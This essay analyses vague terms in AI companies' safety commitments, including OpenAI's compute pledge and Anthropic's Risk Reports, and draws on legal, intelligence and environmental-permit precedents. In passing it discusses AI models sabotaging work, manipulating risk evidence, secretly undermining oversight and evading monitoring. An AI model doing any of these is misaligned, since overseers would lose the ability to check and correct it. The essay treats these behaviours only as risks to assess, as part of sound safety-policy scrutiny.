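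OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". About six people familiar with its work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

In April 2026, Farrow and Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* that four people who had worked on or closely with the team estimated its share of the company's computing power at between 1 and 2 percent, less than the company had pledged (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #16*). When Leike complained, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, reportedly said the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes a further claim that it kept its better hardware for work that made money.

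OpenAI describes the promise differently. Five US senators had asked whether it would honour the 20 percent commitment and, if not, what share safety research was getting. OpenAI replied on 31 July 2024 that it would continue to uphold the commitment "over multiple years", according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the 20 percent was for safety efforts "across the entire company".

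The evidence that the team was short of computing power is strong, because several insiders gave consistent accounts and Leike complained publicly under his own name. It is harder to show that OpenAI as a whole broke the promise. A share of 1 or 2 percent in the first year would be far too low on the first reading in the table, but on schedule if most of the computing was due in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027. OpenAI also made the target easier to reach by counting safety work across the company, which might include filters and testing that its products needed anyway.

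OpenAI could have made the pledge checkable without revealing how many chips it had. It would have needed to set a minimum for each year, define which research counted, and let an outside auditor with access to its records publish the percentage.

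## "Sufficient", "strong" and "low": words about proof and probability

An auditor with the right records could work out what share of OpenAI's computing power was used for safety. But no record shows the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, so companies have to estimate it. Their promises use words such as "sufficiently", "strong" and "low", which don't distinguish between three questions: how much risk is acceptable, how sure the company must be that the risk is no higher than that, and who has to supply the proof.

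A criminal trial separates these questions. The law defines the offence, the jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt to convict, and the prosecution carries the burden of proof, so the defendant is acquitted if the evidence is inconclusive.

The first two questions are easy to confuse in AI safety. Suppose a company decides that a filter may miss at most 1 in 10,000 attempts to get help with a weapon. Testers try to get past it, and it stops every attempt. If the true miss rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of the filter stopping *n* attempts in a row would be about e^(−n/10,000). That chance falls to 5 percent at about 30,000 attempts, so the testers need that many to be 95 percent confident that the filter meets the limit. They need only about 6,900 to be 50 percent confident. If the filter stopped 10,000 attempts in a row, two companies with the same limit could disagree about whether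 it had met that limit, because they required different levels of confidence. This calculation also ignores the fact that real attackers learn from their failures.

### Who has to prove what

OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" risk but has published no cutoff for what counts as sufficient. The Preparedness Framework is also vague about how sure reviewers must be, since the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release if it is "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient.

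Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI uses other standards of proof. The framework covers a release if it has a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Before relaxing its own safeguards, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a competitor has released a dangerous model. OpenAI therefore needs weaker evidence to start precautions than to loosen them, which is sensible if missing a danger does more harm than raising a false alarm.

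The burden of proof shifts after release, because OpenAI promises to review safeguards if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they aren't working as expected. The chief executive or a delegate can also accept "any residual risks" and make decisions without the advisory group, so a release can go ahead even if the group isn't confident.

Anthropic's phrase "strong argument" is clearest on the third question. The developer has to make the argument, so silence or missing evidence counts against the developer. Anthropic also asks for more proof as the danger grows. While a risk of sabotage by a model is "merely plausible", a fairly simple case based on the model's limited abilities may be enough. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, the developer should meet "very high evidentiary standards" and consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic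 describes both ends of this range but gives no test for where a developer falls between them. It also concedes that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment.

The phrase also binds Anthropic less than it seems to. It appears mainly in recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those alone. The company promises to require a strong argument, and to delay development if necessary, when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it.

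Both companies' wording resembles a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can organise the evidence, but somebody still has to decide what is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with not posing "unacceptable risk", and both phrases leave the acceptable amount of risk undefined.

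### "Cannot rule out"

A company can also act whenever it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, which puts the burden of proof on showing safety. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, the first of its models for which it could not clearly rule out the weapons threshold. It added stricter protections, including filters for dangerous requests and tighter security against theft. OpenAI followed the same rule in February 2026 when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, and again in August with Astra.

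The rule matters most when a test is inconclusive. Suppose assessors give a model a 10 percent chance of being over a threshold before they test it. In the test, 80 percent of models over the threshold would show the dangerous ability, and so would 20 percent of models below it. Among 1,000 such models, 100 are over the threshold and 80 of them show the ability, as do 180 of the 900 below it. A model that shows the ability therefore has an 80 in 260 chance, or about 31 percent, of being over the threshold.

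One company adds safeguards when this chance is above 5 percent, and another waits until it is above 50 percent. The table shows what each would do, assuming the second test is independent of the first.

| Evidence | Chance that the model is over the threshold | 5 percent standard | 50 percent standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | Add safeguards | Do nothing |
| Fails one test | 2.7% | Do nothing | Do nothing |
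| Passes one test | 31% | Add safeguards | Do nothing |
| Passes two tests | 64% | Add safeguards | Add safeguards |

The companies make opposite decisions in two of the four cases. The second company can also avoid safeguards by not testing. OpenAI's approach to long-range autonomy has the same weakness.

Comparing the harm from the two possible mistakes can help a company choose a standard. If unnecessary safeguards do harm *C* and the absence of necessary ones does harm *L*, a company that wants the lowest expected harm should add safeguards when the chance that they are needed is above C ÷ (C + L). The standard is 50 percent if the two harms are equal, 5 percent if L is 19 times C, and about 0.1 percent if L is 1,000 times C. For catastrophes, this favours acting on weak evidence. But safeguards also do harm, such as blocking legitimate biologists, and a company that ignored this would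 have to restrict every model.

"Cannot rule out" also needs a number, because no test brings the chance down to zero. OpenAI and Anthropic must have accepted some remaining chance for the models they cleared, but neither has published how small a chance counts as ruled out.

Anthropic has changed the burden of proof for automated AI research. Its October 2024 policy required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds. Under the current policy, a model meets the automated research threshold "if we determine" that it does, so an unclear result leaves the threshold uncrossed.

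This difference may already have mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but also found it "plausible" that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If Anthropic had to act whenever it couldn't rule out a crossing, that finding would be a strong reason to treat the threshold as crossed. Anthropic would then need a full external review of any Risk Report that covered such models and had significant redactions.

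### "Very low" and "low" in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's policy requires an overall risk assessment in every Risk Report but provides no scale for it, and the company has given its headline ratings in words, without number ranges. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run for these reports, concluded that the risk that a model's own actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was "low". Readers couldn't tell whether METR had dropped "very" because it thought the risk was higher.

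The same words can also hide a change. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low" but higher than for earlier models. The risk had risen within its category, and readers could not tell how close it was to the next one. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders could tell that Anthropic's estimate had risen, but not whether it had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

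Describing probabilities in words also makes it hard to check how Anthropic combines its evidence. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the company argues that severe, unnoticed misalignment that broadly affects a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Suppose the chance was 50 percent before considering any evidence, and each claim alone would reduce it to 30 percent, or odds of 3 to 7. If the four claims were independent, the combined odds would be (3/7)⁴, giving a chance of about 3 percent. If they all depended on one assumption, the chance could stay at 30 percent.

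The real case probably lies between these extremes, because part of the argument relies on another claim, that the models are unlikely to be able to secretly undermine oversight. If Anthropic gave numbers, an outsider could see how much it had allowed for this overlap.

"Low" has a further difficulty in this report, because Anthropic sometimes applies it to expected harm, which combines the chance of an event with its size. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in 10 chance of killing 10,000 both give 1,000 expected deaths, so a reader needs to know the size of the event as well as its probability.

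METR has often accepted Anthropic's conclusion while criticising the argument for it. In March, METR (2026) agreed that sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, although it called several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) found that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They based their guess mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect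 a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This was a fairly light review based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it. But Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during the company's review.

Their two judgments are compatible. One assessor might be sure that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, while another thinks it is probably near zero but sees a 1 in 10 chance that it is really 1 in 100. Both estimates average 1 in 1,000, and both assessors could call the risk "low", but the second has much more reason to want better tests. A rating that depends on a model's limited capabilities also has to be reconsidered for each stronger model, whereas good evidence about safeguards might carry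 over.

### Scales for likelihood

Intelligence agencies had the same trouble. In 1951 American analysts described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had helped write the estimate, later told an official that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

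Kent told this story in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, and proposed that each phrase should have a fixed range of probabilities. American intelligence agencies now use the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has its own scale.

| Part of the scale | Kent (1964) | Directive 203 (2015) | IPCC (2010 guidance) |
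|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | "Almost certain": 87–99% | "Almost certain": 95–99% | "Virtually certain": 99–100% |
| Above even | "Probable": 63–87% | "Very likely": 80–95%; "likely": 55–80% | "Very likely": 90–100%; "likely": 66–100% |
| About even | "Chances about even": 40–60% | "Roughly even chance": 45–55% | "About as likely as not": 33–66% |
| Below even | "Probably not": 20–40% | "Unlikely": 20–45%; "very unlikely": 5–20% | "Unlikely": 0–33%; "very unlikely": 0–10% |
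| Lowest | "Almost certainly not": 2–12% | "Almost no chance": 1–5% | "Exceptionally unlikely": 0–1% |

Under Directive 203, "very unlikely" can mean a chance of nearly 1 in 5. If Anthropic used the phrase that way in August, its claim about hidden misalignment would alarm many readers who now find it reassuring. Under the IPCC's definition, the chance would be at most 1 in 10.

Directive 203 also separates likelihood from confidence, and analysts may not express both in the same sentence. The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence too, based on the quality of the evidence and how consistent it is. A company could use the same separation to report METR's October finding, which was a low best estimate held with little confidence.

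AI companies would need a scale with finer steps at the bottom. On the American scale, a 2 percent chance of a global catastrophe is "almost no chance", and the IPCC uses the same phrase for 1 in 200 and 1 in a million. A company could make each category cover probabilities ten times lower than the one above. "Low" might mean a yearly chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 that its models cause a defined catastrophe, and "very low" a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Readers could then dispute whether the company had put the risk in the right category and whether that level of risk was acceptable.

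Publishing a scale isn't enough, because readers may not use it. In a 2009 experiment, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 volunteers what probability they thought each of several sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. Their answers tended to be closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely." The answers also varied widely and were related to the volunteers' political ideology and views on climate change.

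In a study published in 2014, Budescu and colleagues repeated the test with 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. Some participants saw only the words in each sentence but could consult the IPCC's table of meanings. Others saw the number range beside the words. The second group gave answers closer to the official meanings and distinguished better between the phrases, and the pattern held across languages. These studies measured how people understood the words, so they can't show whether readers would make better decisions, but they give a company good reason to put the range beside the word every time the word appears.

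### Would the numbers be false precision?

The main objection to using numbers is that nobody has data on catastrophes caused by AI. A bridge engineer can draw on records of thousands of bridges, but an assessor who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.3 percent may be guessing, and readers may trust the figure because it looks like a measurement. Kent met similar resistance from colleagues he called "poets", who thought such judgments too uncertain for exact odds. Anthropic gave a related reason when it dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin from its tests in 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right margin with confidence.

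The reply to the objection that probability estimates would be guesses is that a company that calls a risk "low" has already made a guess. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that a risk assessment should put a number on uncertainty, even if that number is a guess, and update it as understanding improves. They reviewed five frameworks from 2023 to early 2025 and found that none stated an acceptable level of remaining risk or described a process for estimating probabilities. They point out that NASA often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels of risk at which it would stop. Some worry that critics would attack the companies' figures, but Collman and colleagues answer that inviting such criticism is largely the purpose of giving them.

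These critics expect an honest estimate to count against the companies, but their argument doesn't depend on that. A company that releases a model because the risk is low must have chosen a limit that the risk falls below, even if it hasn't written that limit down.

Some evidence suggests that even rough judgments can contain more information than words convey. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) analysed nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. When they rounded the probabilities to broad categories like those intelligence agencies use, the forecasts became less accurate. But the forecasters predicted events that could be checked fairly soon, and many got regular feedback on their accuracy, which nobody estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe can get.

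The objection is therefore stronger against a single figure than against a range. A company could write "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50, with low confidence", and nobody would mistake that for a measurement. Readers would also learn from such a wide range that the company can't rule out a risk many people would find unacceptable, which they couldn't learn from the word "low".

Outsiders still couldn't test such a range directly, since a year without a catastrophe is consistent with both ends of it. They could test forecasts of smaller events. For example, Anthropic might give a 5 percent chance that outside testers will find a way past a particular monitoring system within six months. If it made 20 separate forecasts at 5 percent, it should expect about one of the events to happen. If eight happened, readers would have good reason to doubt its other estimates too.

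## "Reasonable efforts" and "material breach": how contract law gives loose words content

Businesses also make promises with loose qualifiers. When two businesses disagree about what a qualifier required, a judge has to decide, usually after both sides have handed over their records and testified about them. Judges have interpreted "substantial", "material" and "reasonable" this way for more than a century, and they have rarely set a numerical threshold.

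### A house with the wrong pipe

A customer can't normally refuse to pay for a whole job because of one trivial defect. If the job is complete apart from such defects, lawyers call it substantial performance. A material breach is a failure serious enough to release the other side from its own duties, such as paying.

In the best-known American case on the difference, George Kent ordered a country house that cost more than $77,000, and the specifications called for pipe made by Reading. A subcontractor mistakenly installed pipe from several other makers, and most of the pipe was inside finished walls by the time Kent found out. The builder refused to redo the work and sued for the last $3,483.46, about 4.5 percent of the cost.

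In *Jacob & Youngs, Inc. v Kent*, Cardozo (1921) ruled for the builder on behalf of a divided New York Court of Appeals. If the pipe the builder used was as good as the pipe specified, Kent could deduct only the difference in the house's value, which was "either nominal or nothing", not the cost of tearing out the plumbing. Cardozo wrote that no formula could separate the important from the trivial, so a court had to weigh the purpose of the term, the desire it was meant to satisfy, the excuse for departing from it, and the cruelty of insisting on it. A builder who broke the contract wilfully would get no leniency.

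In 1981 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published five factors for deciding whether a breach is material. They appear in section 241 of its *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of the law that American courts often follow. The table applies them to Kent's house.

| Factor | Kent's house | Kind of breach it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the expected benefit the injured party loses | Almost none, if the other pipe was as good | Minor |
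| How well money can make up for the loss | Fully, since the house was worth about the same | Minor |
| How much the party in breach would forfeit | The final payment, or the cost of demolishing finished work | Minor |
| How likely that party is to put things right | Unlikely, because the builder left the pipe in place | Material |
| Whether that party acted in good faith | It was an oversight, according to the majority | Minor |

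The list has no cutoff, but it narrows the argument by identifying which facts matter and which way each one counts. If the builder had used cheaper pipe on purpose, and Kent had noticed while the walls were still open, most of the right-hand column would change.

The judges in Kent's case still split four to three. In dissent, McLaughlin pointed out that only about two-fifths of the pipe was the right make, and he thought the builder's neglect was so gross that it amounted to intent. He also argued that Kent was entitled to the pipe he had ordered, even if he wanted it on a whim. The judges disagreed about the builder's good faith and about how much a customer's preference should count. A later court can answer those questions more easily than the bare question of whether the builder had done "enough".

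OpenAI's list of evidence for "sufficiently minimize" is less helpful because it names kinds of evidence but not the questions reviewers must use that evidence to answer. A list modelled on section 241 might include how many people a failed safeguard could hurt, how fast staff could correct the failure, and how hard skilled testers had tried to cause one. Two reviewers could still reach different verdicts, but they would have to show which answer they disagreed about.

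### A 21 percent loss and no bright line

Months can pass between signing a merger agreement and completing the merger, so the contract usually lets the buyer withdraw if the target company suffers a "material adverse effect" in the meantime. Drafters rarely attach a number to the phrase.

In *IBP v. Tyson* (2001), the poultry company Tyson tried to abandon its purchase of IBP, a meatpacker whose first-quarter earnings had fallen 64 percent from the year before. Leo Strine, a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, ordered Tyson to complete the deal. He reasoned that a long-term buyer should care about a company's earning power over years. The harm to IBP therefore had to be lasting as well as large to excuse Tyson, and one bad quarter in a cyclical business was not enough.

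Seventeen years later, in *Akorn v. Fresenius*, the same court found a material adverse effect that let a buyer withdraw. Fresenius, a German healthcare group, had agreed in 2017 to buy the American drugmaker Akorn for about $4.3 billion. After several years of growth, Akorn's earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation then fell 55 percent in a year. The judge, Travis Laster, found that the decline had lasted a year and showed no sign of ending, because new competitors had entered the markets for Akorn's main products. Under the contract, most industry-wide problems did not count as material adverse effects, but Akorn had done much worse than its peers.

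Akorn had also promised that it complied with drug regulations, and Fresenius could withdraw if that promise was false in a way reasonably likely to cause a material adverse effect. Akorn had pervasive problems with the reliability of its laboratory data. Laster estimated that fixing them, and waiting for the products they delayed, would reduce Akorn's value by about $900 million, or 21 percent of the $4.3 billion. He held that this was material for a company whose business depends on regulators trusting its data, but he warned against treating the percentage as a bright line.

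The Delaware Supreme Court upheld both rulings that December, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Landmark MAE Ruling* (2018) explains. Its order was three pages long, according to Slack and Glasser's *Material Adverse Effect Clauses and the Delaware Supreme Court*, while Laster's opinion ran to 246 pages, so lawyers who want the reasoning still read Laster's opinion.

A 64 percent fall in a quarter's earnings was not material in one case, while a 21 percent fall in the value of the whole company was material in the other. The outcomes differed because the percentages measured different things, and a drafter who copied either number without stating what it measured would get a very different clause. The next buyer can still learn much from the two opinions about what to measure and for how long. OpenAI's decisions to release Astra and to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra could offer similar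 guidance if the company published its reasoning for both.

*Akorn* also shows that one word can have two cutoffs in a single contract. Akorn had promised to run its business normally "in all material respects" until the deal closed. Laster read "material" in that promise as setting a much lower bar than in "material adverse effect", close to the test in disclosure law, and found that Akorn had broken this promise as well. The Supreme Court did not rule on that point. Companies that use "significant" or "meaningful" in several parts of a safety framework should state whether the word means the same amount each time.

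### Measuring effort

Parties who can't guarantee a result often promise to try. In *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1979), Falstaff, a brewer, bought the Ballantine beer brand for $4 million plus a royalty of 50 cents a barrel for six years, and promised its "best efforts" to keep sales high. Falstaff's new controlling owner then cut Ballantine's advertising and closed distribution centres. Falstaff recovered financially while the brand's sales collapsed, and the seller's bankruptcy trustee sued over the lost royalties.

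The federal appeals court in New York held that Falstaff didn't have to ruin itself for Ballantine and could give reasonable weight to its own interests, but Falstaff could not put its profits first. Once the trustee had shown that Falstaff neglected the brand, Falstaff had to prove that any significant effort to promote sales would have been financially disastrous. The court accepted an estimate of lost royalties based on the sales of two comparable beers.

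Modern contracts more often define the required effort by comparison. Troutman's *Chancery Addresses “Commercially Reasonable Efforts” Clauses* (2024) distinguishes inward-facing clauses, which compare a company's efforts with its own practice, from outward-facing clauses, which compare them with those of similar companies. The Delaware Court of Chancery decided three cases on such clauses in 2024. In each, a large company had bought a smaller medical company and promised extra payments if the smaller company's product reached certain milestones. The buyer could run the business as it saw fit, provided it used "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the milestones.

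In *Himawan v. Cephalon*, Cephalon had paid $250 million up front to buy the developer of an antibody and owed more if regulators approved the antibody for two separate uses, according to Morris James' *Chancery Determines Pharmaceutical Company Complied with Merger Agreement’s Requirement*. Cephalon and its successor dropped one of the uses after disappointing trials. The contract measured the buyer's efforts against those of a company with substantially the same resources and expertise. Gibson Dunn (2024) reports that the judge therefore had to decide whether a reasonable actor in those circumstances would have continued. He found no breach, and the Delaware Supreme Court (2025) affirmed for the same reasons.

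Alexion lost under another external standard, with the Delaware Court of Chancery comparing its efforts to those of similarly situated companies. Alexion had bought Syntimmune for $400 million up front and up to $800 million more for eight milestones. It paused a clinical trial and later dropped the drug. AstraZeneca had taken over Alexion that year and wanted savings from the merger. Goodwin (2025) recounts that Alexion's own staff and a consultant had found enough evidence to continue, while the estimated chance of success in two diseases fell from 30 and 34 percent to 10 percent each in Alexion's internal models. The court held that a similar company without pressure to find merger savings would not have dropped the drug when Alexion did.

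After finding that Alexion owed $130 million for the first milestone, the court awarded more than $180 million in damages in June 2025. It also ruled that Syntimmune had broken a promise about how it manufactured the drug, which entitled Alexion to about $12 million. The case was still unfinished last August, when Zurn (2026) was calculating the interest for a final judgment in *Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*

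*Earnouts* (2024), a post on a blog for deal lawyers, compares the two contracts and notes that larger drug companies later acquired both buyers. The hypothetical company in each test shared some of the real buyer's circumstances, but not all. A drafter who measures a company's conduct against that of similar companies should therefore list which circumstances count. Otherwise the company can argue that any similar company with the same budget, owner and deadlines would have done the same.

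Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* recounts that Johnson & Johnson paid $3.4 billion up front for Auris, a maker of surgical robots. The contract required the company to follow its own usual practice for "priority medical device products" of similar commercial potential at a similar stage, so the trial judge could compare its treatment of Auris's robot with its treatment of Velys, a robot of its own. Quinn Emanuel reports that the judge awarded $900 million for the missed milestones, after weighting each payment by the chance of success the parties had estimated at the time of the merger.

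In January, LeGrow (2026) upheld the finding on efforts on appeal in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*. Because of the word "priority", Johnson & Johnson could not give the robot lower priority whenever profits or competition favored other projects. Without that word, the company might have met the standard by choosing a neglected project as the comparison.

The sellers lost on a more precise term. The contract tied the payments to 510(k) clearance, the American regulator's route for approving devices that are substantially equivalent to ones already on sale. The regulator closed that route for the robot's first use in general surgery and required a more demanding review. The trial judge had held that an implied duty of good faith required the company to pursue that review. As Arnold & Porter (2026) explain, the Supreme Court reversed that holding because the contract expressly named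 the 510(k) route. The parties could have foreseen the change and provided for it. Selendy Gay (2026), the sellers' law firm, puts the final judgment at about $811 million, down from more than $1 billion.

An AI company that names a benchmark in a threshold takes a similar risk. If the benchmark becomes useless, a literal reader will conclude that no model can cross the threshold. The drafter can avoid this by adding a rule for choosing a replacement.

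### Anthropic's competitor clauses

Anthropic's commitments about competitors, which it calls "necessarily high-level and limited", contain two efforts clauses. It promises to require a strong argument for safety when it alone has a highly capable model, but only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

Another commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then at least match those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay development until it does. Anthropic promises "best efforts" only in assessing that risk reduction, so the duty to match it is firmer than a quick reading suggests. But the condition is hard to meet, because the commitment doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless or has safeguards Anthropic can't verify.

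The last commitment concerns individual safeguards. If a competitor adopts one that is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

| Promise | Inward yardstick | Outward yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| "Best efforts" to assess competitors' safeguards | The care Anthropic takes when it assesses its own | What another developer with similar money and staff would do to find out |
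| "Significant effort" to match a better safeguard | The people and time Anthropic gives its priority safety projects | The people and time that other developers spent on the same safeguard |

For "best efforts", comparing a company's conduct with its own practice is more usable than comparing it with other companies' practice. Few companies build models this capable, and they have no established practice for inspecting each other's safeguards, so a comparison between companies would rely on guesswork. Anthropic does have a practice for its own models. Under the rule in *Bloor*, it would also have to show that it had tried every significant step short of a ruinous one. Those steps could include asking the competitor directly or paying a reviewer whom both companies trust.

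The outward yardstick suits "significant effort" better, because the trigger already compares Anthropic's costs with the competitor's. Suppose a competitor uses 120 engineer-months to build a monitoring system, and two other developers copy it with about 80 each. Anthropic puts in 6, makes little progress and stops. Few assessors would call that effort significant, since it is 5 percent of the competitor's and under 8 percent of what the other developers needed.

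Comparing Anthropic's effort with its own practice could give either answer. If its ordinary safety projects get two engineers, it followed its usual practice, and if its priority projects get 15, it fell far short. Anthropic could remove the ambiguity by promising the staff and funding of a priority safety project, much as the Auris sale agreement referred to "priority medical device products". An outsider would still need to see the staffing records to check compliance.

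### How drafters avoid the argument

The simplest method is to define the term, as Anthropic does with "significantly redacted", which helps determine when a Risk Report needs outside review. A public report is significantly redacted if it omits information that a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important, so that its readers "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". This is better than counting redacted lines, because a single missing number can matter more than several pages. But the definition uses loose words of its own, "important" and "meaningfully", and Anthropic's own officers and oversight bodies decide whether a report meets it. Anthropic chooses not to define "catastrophic risk" precisely, using the term in its "plain meaning" and leaving statutory definitions to separate documents.

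Parties can also make a term a condition, so that nobody has to ask whether a breach was serious. Cardozo allowed this if they used "apt and certain words". Kent could have written that no final payment was due unless every length of pipe came from Reading. A company could similarly promise not to release a model until a named outside tester has delivered a report. Releasing it a day before the report arrived would break the promise, even if the report was favourable.

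Contracts for computing services often replace "reliable" with a target service level and a credit for missing it. A provider might promise that its service will be available 99.9 percent of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and refund 10 percent of the monthly fee if it misses the target, without the customer having to prove any loss. An AI company could promise that staff will review 95 percent of its most serious misuse alerts within an hour, publish the monthly figure, and pay a fixed sum to an independent safety fund whenever it falls short. This works for routine tasks that happen often enough to measure, but not for preventing a catastrophe. If the payment is too small, the company may also treat it as a fee for missing the target.

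When the parties expect a technical disagreement, they can name an expert to settle it. Merger contracts often send disputes over a target's final accounts to an independent accountant, whose decision binds both sides. A good clause states the question, the documents the expert will see, the deadline, and who pays. In a safety framework, the question might be whether a trial's results meet a capability threshold. That is narrow enough for a biologist or a security engineer to answer without deciding whether the company should release the model.

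As a fallback, courts interpret wording that stays unclear against the party that wrote it. They apply this rule most readily to insurance policies and other standard forms that the customer had no chance to negotiate, and much less readily to deals between companies with lawyers on both sides. A safety framework resembles an insurance policy because the company writes every word. The rule would have favoured the critics in February's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

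The rule applies to ambiguous terms, where a court can choose between two readings, so it doesn't supply a cutoff for "significant". A company could go further by promising to treat every borderline case as if it had crossed the threshold. People would still disagree about which cases are borderline, but the company would no longer gain from leaving the word vague.

### What a pledge lacks

All these methods developed between parties who could sue each other. A safety framework is usually a one-sided pledge, and American courts generally don't enforce a promise if nothing was given in return. They make some exceptions, such as when a person reasonably relied on the promise and was harmed as a result, but a member of the public who read a framework online would struggle to qualify. A customer or investor could negotiate to include the same promise in a contract, which they could then enforce.

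Without a lawsuit, outsiders also can't make the company hand over its documents. The sellers of Syntimmune won with the help of evidence from inside Alexion, including the views of staff who wanted to continue. From press releases alone, they would have read that the drug had disappointed and Alexion had moved on. This lack of access affects the inward yardstick most, because a company's usual practice is mainly visible from inside.

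No one receives damages when a company breaks a safety commitment. This affects what the words should mean as well as who enforces them, because substantial performance is lenient only where money can make up for the shortfall. Cardozo could forgive the wrong pipe because the builder could pay Kent for any difference in value. A company that runs eleven of twelve promised safety tests can't compensate the public for the risk that the twelfth would have revealed. By the logic of section 241, a small omission should count as material more readily in a safety promise than in a building contract.

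Finally, Johnson & Johnson could not delete "priority" from its contract when the word became inconvenient unless the sellers agreed. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, can propose a change, and the board can approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must record the changes and publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so Anthropic can change what a word requires without amending the text. Anthropic could give the policy some of the firmness of a contract by publishing those interpretations and promising that any change that loosens a commitment will take effect only after 90 days and won't apply to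 models already in training.

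## "Significant" pollution: how environmental permits turn words into limits

In the United States, a company that pollutes the air or water usually works under a permit that a regulator writes and the company can't change. The company measures its pollution and reports the results, and private citizens can sue if it breaks a limit. Beveridge & Diamond's *Water Issues on the Horizon in the Second Half of 2026* (2026) warns the law firm's clients that citizens' groups increasingly find their targets in public compliance reports. The laws behind these permits use words as vague as those in AI safety frameworks, including "significant" and "sufficient", so regulators have had to turn them into limits that an inspector can check.

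### One word, many numbers

Under the Clean Air Act, a large plant in an area with clean air needs a permit before it makes any change that significantly increases its emissions. To get the permit, the owner must install the best available pollution controls, which can be expensive. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines "significant" with a list of annual amounts in its rule *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, which the government publishes online in the eCFR. The table shows part of the list.

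| Pollutant | Significant increase, in tons per year |
|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 100 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 40 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 40 |
| Fine particles (PM2.5), direct emissions | 10 |
| Sulfuric acid mist | 7 |
| Lead | 0.6 |

The cutoff for carbon monoxide is more than 160 times the cutoff for lead. By default, EPA also treats any increase in a regulated pollutant missing from the list as significant, so polluters face a stricter rule where the list has a gap. A safety framework could copy both ideas, with lower cutoffs for deadlier weapons and a rule that any measurable help counts where the company hasn't yet set a cutoff.

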